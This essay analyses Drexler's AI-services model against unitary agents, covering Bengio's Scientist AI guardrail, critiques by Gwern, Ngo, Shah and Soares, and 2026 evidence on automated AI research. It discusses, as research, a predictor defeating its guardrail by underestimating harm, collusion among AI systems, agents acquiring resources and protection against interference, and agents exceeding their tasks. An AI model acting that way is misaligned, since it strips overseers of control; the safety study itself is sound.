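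In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme will run until the end of 2027 and now concentrates on open-source tools that let many AI agents produce machine-checked proofs. A planned database will store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text, and will accept a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. The tools' first main use is cybersecurity. By late 2026, ARIA had updated its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each verified system.

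Verified software has a good record. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter. But a proof about a program needs a much smaller model than a proof about a power grid or a society. Davidad's larger idea remains untested because ARIA changed its own programme's direction before anyone had built the gatekeeper.

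### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, also separates judgement from action, but he tries to make the judge trustworthy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to calculate the probability of an answer. The paper suggests using it to help scientists, help people develop more capable AI safely, and block dangerous actions by AI agents. Such a system could serve as a critic in an open agency. Drexler expected critics to be imperfect and wanted several independent ones, so his approach depends less on any one being honest.

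The nonprofit LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current design and a formal argument for its safety. The design has two main safeguards. The first, contextualisation, separates claims from facts in the training data. For example, the data records that a nurse said a boy has measles, and the predictor has to estimate whether he does. This is meant to let the predictor learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals.

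The second, consequence invariance, means that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them. The Scientist AI predictor would train only on a fixed dataset, so it would receive no reward for influencing anyone.

When the larger system has to act, ordinary program code that people can inspect manages the work and consults the predictor about possible harm. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if

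ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α

Here p₁ is the probability of harm with the answer, p₀ is the probability without it, and α is a limit set in advance. If an answer would raise the risk from 1 to 2 per cent, the difference is about 0.70, which exceeds a limit of 0.5, so the system gives no answer.

A predictor could defeat this guardrail by underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that to cause a disaster, it would usually have to do so consistently across many questions. If it needed 20 particular yes-or-no answers and each were decided by a coin toss, the chance of getting them all would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Training that takes no account of consequences does not favour that pattern. According to their theorem, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. But a network's answers are not independent, and a single learned feature could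 tilt many of them in the same direction. The theorem therefore has to assume that dangerous predictors are rare, which the paper defends with further arguments.

The result covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build around the predictor. The paper gives requirements for contextualisation but no finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the paper proposes experiments to test them. Later in July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero is also researching extensions that act as agents, which the safety argument for the predictor does not cover.

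## The case that unified agents will be built or will emerge

LawZero's decision to study agents as well as predictors fits an older objection to every design that keeps AI from acting. The objection is that people who own a system that only gives answers will want one that also acts on them, and that the system that acts may also think better. Some critics who raised it agreed that a world of AI services would be safer than a world of unitary agents, but doubted that it would last.

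### Agents against tools

From 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. He called such a system a tool. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would beat tools both in the market and in intelligence. The market argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the slower steps come to dominate the total time. If an AI system needs nine hours for a job and a person then needs one hour to check the result, the whole process will take at least an hour however fast the AI becomes.

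| AI system | AI's work | Person's check | Total | Gain in speed from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1.1 times |
| 9 times faster | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 times |
| 90 times faster | 0.1 hours | 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 11 times |

Having a person check the AI's decisions costs little at first, but becomes relatively more expensive with every improvement in the AI. An owner might then remove the person even if the AI makes somewhat worse decisions alone.

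Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't even grandmasters did well by picking among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, more and more victories came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

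Chess is an unusually favorable example for the argument, because the goal never changes and a lost game harms nobody. Drexler expected people to keep making strategic decisions themselves, because checking a plan is worth an hour if a bad one could ruin a company. Gwern accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but thought "the pressure will always be there".

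The argument about intelligence is less obvious. A system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose engineers want to know at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a component fails. A learner given results at random temperatures needs on the order of 1,000 of them to find the limit to within a degree. If it can pick the temperatures, it can start at 500, see whether the component survives, and halve the remaining range with each test, so it needs only ten tests (2¹⁰ is 1,024). For an acceptable error ε, measured as a share of the whole range, choosing the temperatures reduces the number of tests from roughly 1/ε to roughly log₂(1/ε).

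Gwern found useful choices of this kind at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to keep computing. A training program can choose its examples and the size of each adjustment, and other programs can choose the network's design. A system can also act on its surroundings and learn from what happens. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

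A short proof completes the case. Everything a tool can do, an agent can do too, since it can always decline to act. If T is the set of a tool's options and A the larger set of an agent's, then

best result in A ≥ best result in T

Gwern said this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. Agents are also harder to build, and training them may take much more computation.

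The inequality compares the best that each kind of system could do, and leaves out what must be given up to make the system safe. It is also a weaker objection to Drexler than to Karnofsky, because Drexler's services include agents with bounded tasks. For example, a program that chooses its own training examples affects only its training, and stops when training stops. One reader of the essay, who worked in high-frequency trading, said that trading programs are among the most autonomous AI systems in use and that their owners still restrict them tightly. But by Gwern's reasoning, competing developers have a reason to keep widening a system's task if each additional thing it can control improves its results.

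A planning system might even recommend that people let it act as an agent. According to the post *Tools want to become agents*, a tool that looks for the best way to reach a goal will consider all its controller's resources, including the AI itself, and the best plan may be to let the AI carry out the work. People can reject the suggestion, though it would be correct by the standard they had set.

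A later version of the argument drops the assumption that developers decide how agent-like a system is. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. On this view, a developer who trains a system only to get better results on hard problems also gives it some agency.

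### Tasks that resist division

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo challenged Drexler's model in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several months of conversations with him. Ngo summarized his objection as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unitary agent.

Ngo's main reason was that many complex tasks do not split into parts. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. It came from conversations and reading, drew on much of his background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another service that writes essays.

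Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might well contain modules, but he objected to requiring that people specify each module's role, or at least understand it. Networks trained end to end on a whole task were already outperforming systems that people had designed in stages, and learned representations were outperforming human-made ones. He thought this was because people aren't clever enough to know how the best cognitive structures work. Modules found by training may resemble the lobes of a brain, which nobody would call services, and a system built from them could be dangerous in all the familiar ways.

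Even if tasks can be divided, the services may need the same abilities. People use largely the same faculties to plan a holiday and to plan a research project. Ngo thought it would be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a system that could also learn new tasks quickly without retraining. He called this ability meta-learning and thought it fitted poorly with Drexler's model. A system with this ability begins to resemble the general agent that the services were supposed to replace.

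Ngo made two further, weaker points. He observed that humans, the only known general intelligences, are individuals with open-ended goals, and that search with large amounts of computing resembles evolution more than careful design. He also suspected that researchers favour agents because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had just summarised Drexler's 210-page report, disagreed with both. He thought the history of technology was a better guide than the history of evolution, and pointed out that AI researchers had built many systems, such as expert systems, without picturing an agent. Ngo answered that no past technology could do every human task, so the history of technology doesn't settle what a technology with that ability would look like. Both relied only on analogies here, but Shah accepted that the disagreement about dividing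 up tasks depended entirely on how well that division works.

Ngo conceded a good deal. He was sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For example, a program could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. In a later exchange, he said he expected services to spread through the economy but never become fully comprehensive, while separate research on general agents continued and eventually overtook them.

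### How services might turn into an agent

Ngo argued that even if Drexler is right that the first superintelligent system will be a collection of services, it would behave much more like a single agent than he claimed.

He imagined a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or on how another carries it out. The company has no reason to keep paying the executive. Once it removes such people, its narrow systems merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and the owners may well tell it to "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this was dangerous, and according to Ngo he considered it more relevant than other threats.

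Shah expected people to keep making the important decisions for a long time, at least until AI had helped to cure cancer or end global poverty. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps: he nearly always follows its directions after checking that the road isn't closed. Because the AI does most of the thinking, a human check need not slow a company much. Ngo replied that the person would then resemble a board of directors, and the AI a chief executive who does as it likes while someone stands ready to stop it. Shah thought even this would give people significant control compared with what they would have over a superintelligence with a long-term goal. The comparison supports Drexler only if the directors can find out what the executive is doing, and real boards depend heavily on what executives tell them.

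Ngo's other route to an agent starts from combining services. Someone or something has to decide which services a new task needs, put them together, and change the arrangement when it fails. A system that does this for arbitrary tasks needs a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. Training it would probably require what Ngo called arbitrarily long episodes.

An episode is one complete training attempt, from the start of the task to the final score. A translation system's episode can last seconds, but a system that directs the construction of a railway gets its score only when trains run. Training then rewards any earlier actions that helped, which could include acquiring money, allies or protection against interference. Even if every service the system directs is bounded, the system could still use those services as means to a long-term goal.

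Ngo guessed that Drexler would also divide the overseer into bounded services, and Shah confirmed that he would argue this himself. The later open agency proposal divides the work this way, so no system has to run for the length of the project. This answers the objection in principle but leaves open Ngo's doubt about whether an overseer divided this way could compete with one that learns from complete projects.

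Shah did not accept all of Drexler's reasons for thinking services are safe. Drexler had stressed that systems of services need not maximise expected utility. Shah replied that a service could come close to doing so and still be safe, because its safety depends on the limits of its task. Ngo asked whether such a service would seize more resources if they helped it do its limited task. Shah said it would, but he hoped it would find no way to seize and use large resources within its time limit.

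The kind of limit therefore matters. Suppose a system has to produce ten batteries and gains nothing from an eleventh. It may still have reason to acquire more guards and spare factories, because they raise its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent. A cap on the value of the result doesn't remove this incentive. A deadline of one hour removes most of it, because guards and factories take longer to obtain. But many tasks that people will want done, such as the railway, can't be finished in an hour.

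One reader of Ngo's comments worried that dangerous services would come first, because services that reduce risk, such as help with moral and political problems, seem to need broad reasoning, whereas a narrow technical problem-solver can be enough to increase it. Another critic asked why anyone would wait before assembling an agent from the available services or using them to design one. If someone did so as soon as it became possible, there would be almost none of the time Drexler wanted for preparing defences.

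### Soares's dilemma and Drexler's reply

In July 2022, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the harshest version of the objection in a post reviewing the field's main research plans. He wrote it as short dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and warned that he might be misrepresenting them.

Soares's imaginary Eric proposes to split AI into separate services, none of which has goals for the future. Soares expected that either the split would "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", leaving services too weak to matter, or one of the parts would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He considered the plan an attempt to avoid the central problem, though he thought it good that some people were trying to do so.

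Soares called that problem the sharp left turn. He expected that an AI's abilities would at some point start to extend rapidly to many new fields, but that whatever had kept its behaviour acceptable in training would not. An AI might gain these abilities outside training, with its developers having no chance to correct them, much as people get most of their technical knowledge from culture and textbooks rather than from changes in their genes. If a service went through such a turn, the boundary around its task would fail too.

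He also predicted that unified systems would gain abilities faster and "end the world" before people using separate services could prevent it. This argument is about speed, so it would hold even if every service were perfectly safe.

In the discussion below davidad's December 2022 proposal, someone quoted Soares's dilemma alongside a language model's imitation of Soares. Drexler addressed his reply to "GTP-Nate" and wrote that the objection confused the services model with his separate argument about collusion. That argument holds that collusion among superintelligent systems is fragile under conditions that are quite natural to create, and it doesn't assume that intelligence must be limited. The 2019 report also included services that perform at a superintelligent level.

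The reply corrects a misunderstanding. Soares pictured narrow components and even took Drexler's machine language to be one that is safe because it can't express too much. But Drexler had claimed that QNRs could express more than any human language. If the components can be as intelligent as people like, they need not be too weak to matter.

The other half of the dilemma remains, because Drexler's answer doesn't rule out Soares's point that a sufficiently intelligent part might have dangerous goals. Drexler relied on other systems to judge that part's proposals and on people to withhold the means of carrying them out, so that one bad component could do only limited harm. His approach therefore depends on whether the systems would act together, rather than on whether each one is aligned. That question may be easier to answer, but it is also empirical. Nor does his approach address the race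 between laboratories, since making collusion difficult in one doesn't constrain the others. In another discussion, a critic asked Drexler how people could use weaker systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

### Who would pay for an agent

Drexler claimed in 2019 that general agents would add no value to a world with comprehensive services, and in 2023 he still knew of "no persuasive argument" that powerful unitary agents were worth more. A commenter on his 2023 review replied that the claim holds for the productive economy but not for an individual who wants more money. The commenter argued that an agent that earns money in any way it can, with little or no supervision, is enormously valuable to that person.

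The objection is that there can be private demand for agents that have no social value. Suppose an agent costs its owner £1 million and wins £10 million from other traders by reacting to the same news a second earlier. The owner gains £9 million, but society as a whole loses £1 million because the winnings only changed hands. A list of useful human tasks would not include this kind of trading, yet somebody would pay for it. The owner may also prefer not to approve each step, since doing so takes time and makes it harder to deny knowing what the agent did.

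Drexler had already described a similar money-making system among the dangers of his own model. The objection weakens his forecast more than his design, since it gives no reason to think that people need unitary agents to cure diseases or build factories. But it does mean that the usefulness of services won't by itself keep agents off the market. Laws could make owners liable for what their agents do, as they already do for some other dangerous property.

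Military demand raises the same difficulty. The commenter argued that if one side automates slightly more of its forces than the other, it can react faster, so each side has to match the other until both have automated everything. Another reader replied that officers would rather have many cheap drones than the smartest possible robot. But something still has to direct the drones, and the pressure for speed applies there too.

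The economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier criticised Drexler's social reasoning, made an economic case for the other side. In a February 2019 post, "How lumpy AI services?", he compared the fear of a few giant AI agents with the old prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Hanson had long argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy" enough, meaning concentrated in a few large advances, for one small project to overtake the rest of the world. He saw a related argument about tasks in Drexler's report.

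If progress consists of many improvements of 1 per cent each, a developer five improvements ahead leads by about 5 per cent, and competitors can buy or copy what it has. Firms also gain from specialising and trading, because no firm can be first at everything. But a firm that makes a single discovery that multiplies ability by a hundred may not need other firms.

Hanson's argument counts against a sudden takeover by one system. It gives less reason to expect that the competing systems will be narrow services, since ten general agents can compete in a market just as ten thousand specialists can. Whether the systems are narrow depends on whether it is cheaper to build one system for many tasks or a separate one for each, and Ngo's point about shared faculties bears on that question.

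Ngo and Shah also disagreed about what researchers should do. Ngo thought that agents would eventually overtake services because their internal structure is more efficient and they try harder to improve themselves. Shah granted that agents might improve faster. Ngo added that reducing a large risk by a small fraction can be worth more than nearly eliminating a small one. For example, cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine tenths removes 4.5. Shah replied that if services came first, people with enough time could use them to build global systems that control any later agents, much as governments control most people today. He put the chance of something like this at perhaps 5 per cent, a number he called completely made up. He also noted that one person was working on the services model and tens or hundreds on agents, so the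 services model could deserve more attention even if it wasn't the most likely future.

### Three disputed questions

Drexler and his critics agree that AI services are possible and that somebody may build a dangerous agent. Three questions divide them:

- How do developers build capability? Drexler expected them to combine systems with separate tasks, and later to assign separate roles to general models. Ngo expected training on whole tasks to produce better results than any division people could understand. A commenter on the post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* already saw a trend towards "one huge system" in GPT-4.
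- Do separate systems stay separate? Drexler's safeguards require each system to keep to its task and to judge the others honestly. Soares expected a sufficiently general component to outgrow its limits, and Ngo expected companies to remove the limits themselves to save time.
- Does knowledge held outside a model help people oversee it? Drexler thought that people could read and correct a shared store more easily than a network's weights. Ngo's argument about learned representations suggests that the most useful store would be one that machines had organised for themselves, and people might then understand it no better than they understand the weights.

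## Whether AI has since developed as services or as general agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In his 2023 review, Drexler compared the report with what had happened since and concluded that his abstract model of AI development "fits today's reality quite well", although the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

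### Drexler's own score

The review goes through the report section by section. Drexler thought events had confirmed his account of research automation, since developers were using language models to write training data for other models and to give feedback on their behaviour. He had also distinguished learning from acting, and language models had acquired broad knowledge of the world from text without acting in it. This reduced the need to train agents by trial and error in realistic settings, which eased one of his worries.

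Later developments weakened other sections. Drexler had argued that a general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services, because developers would have to pack every function into one system. But a single language model could perform many functions, and he conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut the argument. He had also pictured a fairly flat market in which embeddings would match each task to one of many narrow services. By 2023 he thought that stable patterns of delegation, as in an open agency, were closer to what developers were building.

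He left some claims unscored because the circumstances they describe had not arisen. One was that human oversight need not slow AI research once advances in AI strongly speed up further research.

In new forecasts, Drexler also expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, coordinate other models and become "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents", though with a different internal structure. This narrows his disagreement with his critics, because a customer could not tell such a service from a general agent by using it. Only its internal organisation and the limits on its work would distinguish the two.

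In "Orchestrating Intelligence" (June 2025), an essay in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, Drexler argues that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role in the emerging AI ecosystem. That describes current practice well, but it also makes his original forecast harder to refute, because the spread of general models is not evidence against specialisation if each one counts as a specialist.

Readers disagree about Drexler's record. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credited Drexler in his newsletter Import AI (2026) with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. A sympathetic guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, treats his rejection of anthropomorphism as central to his thinking. Under one copy of the guide, a commenter complained that an essay from the newsletter offered "vague big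 metaphors that fail to explain anything mechanistically". Under another, a commenter asked why anyone should trust a forecaster with such a poor long-term record. Someone pointed out in reply that in 1986 Drexler had predicted a global hypertext system, and that he has almost entirely stopped predicting dates. His 2019 forecasts are therefore about the form AI would take, and four are specific enough to check.

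### Research automation

Drexler expected AI to speed up AI research task by task, with developers in charge and no system rewriting itself. The most detailed evidence about whether this has happened comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and much of it is the company's account of its own work.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 26 per cent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, which includes work where Claude does large parts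 of a task under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic drew these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

Handing more tasks to AI does not necessarily speed up progress. OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but expected the overall pace of research to increase less than these measures because research has many bottlenecks. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold based on the pace itself, at two years' worth of progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. In its August 2026 risk report, the company estimated that progress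 had accelerated by less than a factor of two.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, soon questioned that finding after reading the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

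METR also spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research, with access to test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one (1.9 less 80 per cent of the extra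 0.9).

These numbers are uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds METR's caution that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details might show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions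 in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

In a filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on the gains it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner notes that the filing gives neither a date nor a size for those gains. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing its research staff.

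Staff report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures could be right under Amdahl's law. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and did nothing for the remainder, the whole would take

0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time, so the pace would only double. People may also simply overrate how much a tool helps them.

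The limited evidence so far supports Drexler's forecast of how AI would improve. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and its researchers use the models they have to help build better ones. METR found that people were in control and that AI worked mostly as an assistant. But his critics could accept all of this, because an intelligence explosion that happened over a series of newly trained models would leave people as little time to prepare as one inside a single machine. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

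Opinions on what comes next vary widely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some experts at a July 2025 workshop, held before these figures existed, regarded AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Some of the recent progress also has a more ordinary explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

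### One general model in many roles

Developers built general models instead of the specialised systems that Drexler expected, because one kind of training turned out to serve many purposes. A network that learns to predict all sorts of text has to predict the French translation of an English sentence, the next line of a program, and a doctor's reply to a patient, so it acquires some skill at all three without being trained for any of them alone. Developers adapt the network to particular jobs in the ways Drexler described in 2023, and connect it to other programs so that it can search the web or run code.

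Recent products do contain some division of labour. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, can run parallel subagents, as *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* describes. The main system splits a job into parts, which the subagents work on at the same time. The product also includes safety classifiers to recognise dangerous requests. From outside, this looks a little like Drexler's service that coordinates other services.

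But the skill remains in a general model. Ngo's prediction that building shared abilities once would be more efficient has held up better than Drexler's expectation that a translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Drexler's fallback position, that general systems can fill separate roles, has also held up, but these systems lack the protection that narrow components would have given.

### Single agents and groups at equal cost

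Even if general models can fill separate roles, dividing the work may not improve the results. Early enthusiasm for groups of language models rested largely on unfair comparisons. A group that discusses a question calls the model many times, and researchers often compared it with one model answering once.

A fairer test gives the single model the same budget. Suppose *K* copies of a model debate for *T* rounds, and from the second round on each reads the others' latest answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent attempts the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) would buy:

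k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

Here *r* is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and answer. With five copies, two rounds, and prompts as long as answers, *r* is 0.5 and *k* is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. The debate should therefore be compared with one model that tries the question 20 times and gives its most frequent answer.

An experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025) shows why this matters. Five copies of a model answered each question separately and then debated. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives these results:

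| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One copy answers once | 67.0% |
| Majority vote of five separate answers | 74.7% |
| The five copies debate | 71.5% |

The debate beat the single answer by more than 4 points. But a vote on the copies' answers from before the discussion did better still and used less compute. In this experiment, the benefit came from having several attempts, and discussion reduced it.

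The same pattern appears in most of the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited. Groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models that sampled several answers or had a matched budget. The single model did better in all eight studies that made such comparisons, while groups did better in the ninth, which used another kind of baseline. Groups had beaten a model answering once in 123 comparisons, but they lost their advantage in 53 of these when the model could answer several times.

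*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with groups of agents under the same limit on thinking tokens. The questions required several linked steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Single agents matched or beat groups. The paper also found that the budget controls of some commercial models, particularly Gemini 2.5, and flaws in standard benchmarks can exaggerate groups' performance.

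One reason is that copies with the same evidence cannot give each other new information. They can only persuade each other, for better or worse. Suppose that in each round a copy with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and a copy with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the copies start out right, the expected change is

(1 − p) × a − p × b

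This is positive only if *p* is below a / (a + b). With *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.1, the limit is 75 per cent. Copies that are right 60 per cent of the time gain 6 percentage points from a round of discussion, while those that are right 80 per cent of the time lose 2. In this simple model, more accurate copies gain less from discussion. Kim and colleagues (2026) observed a similar pattern in tasks that require tools, where the gains from coordination levelled off once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks alone.

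Groups should do better when each member knows something the others don't. If three agents each hold one binary digit and must say whether the sum is odd, they need all three digits to answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an openly available model on a task of this sort, in which each copy saw only some of the clues. The copies failed to combine their clues effectively. Debate did better than independent answers with a smaller budget, but worse than random guessing among the four options and worse than a placebo in which copies received mismatched messages. Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up with single agents in two other situations: when a single agent can't make good use of everything in a very long prompt, and when the group uses more computing.

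These results count against dividing a system into parts to improve performance. They support Ngo's suspicion that something gets lost when parts of a system pass their understanding to one another. Still, the best-performing method was hardly a unitary agent, since it made several independent attempts and then chose among them by a fixed rule. Drexler's open agency also begins with independent proposals, and he wanted separation because it makes proposals easier to check. If separation lowers scores by about 4 points on questions like these, some buyers would accept that for a system they can control and others would not.

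### Longer tasks and the demand for agents

In 2019 Drexler claimed that general agents would add no compelling value to a world with comprehensive AI services. Since then, people have shown considerable interest in systems that plan and act on their own for hours.

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how long a task such systems can manage. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then let a model attempt them. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the human working time of the tasks it completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself runs. Understanding AI gives these approximate values:

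| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, so it doubled about every five months.

Half the time is a low standard for work that matters. METR's report for early 2026 put the public frontier at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success, with a range from 5 to 61 hours, but at only about an hour and a half for 80 per cent, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap between them is not closing in relative terms. If success falls with task length *t* (in hours) along a standard S-shaped curve through both points, it is

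P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / 12)^(2/3))

On this curve, a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person about 44 seconds. An extrapolation that far from the data is unreliable, but it illustrates why a system that can sometimes do a day and a half's work may still need somebody to check it. METR's reviewers also rejected as illegitimate at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Anthropic finds that in everyday use, too, Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

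Horizons measure agents' ability but give little indication of demand for them, which usage shows more directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by 2026 Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, accounted for 4.5 per cent of all public code contributions on the hosting site GitHub, about 2.6 million a week. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, and their use of agents is growing faster than other teams'.

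Drexler underestimated how much people would want general-purpose systems that take actions. But most of this demand is for agents that finish an assigned job, such as fixing a program, and he always counted those as services. The figures don't show how many people give their agents open-ended goals, the subject of the dispute about unitary agents.

Longer jobs weaken the protection that Shah expected from time limits, since a fast system can take thousands of actions on a task that takes a person 12 hours. Agents have gone beyond their tasks in cases serious enough to need separate discussion.

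### What people still decide

Drexler predicted that people would hand tactical decisions to AI and keep strategic ones. The laboratories say this has happened. OpenAI says the system it calls a research intern works on well-defined tasks under human direction. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The Decoder reports that Anthropic described three possible futures in June 2026 and said it was heading for the one in which efficiency keeps growing but people still set the direction.

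The boundary between the two sorts of decision is moving. Anthropic compared researchers' choices of their next step with those its models would have made. The best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to gentic.news's summary of the company's essay. People kept their advantage in deciding which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. Choosing a next step is closer to tactics than to strategy, but a research strategy consists partly of such choices. Researchers will need a reason to overrule a model if its suggestions are usually better than theirs.

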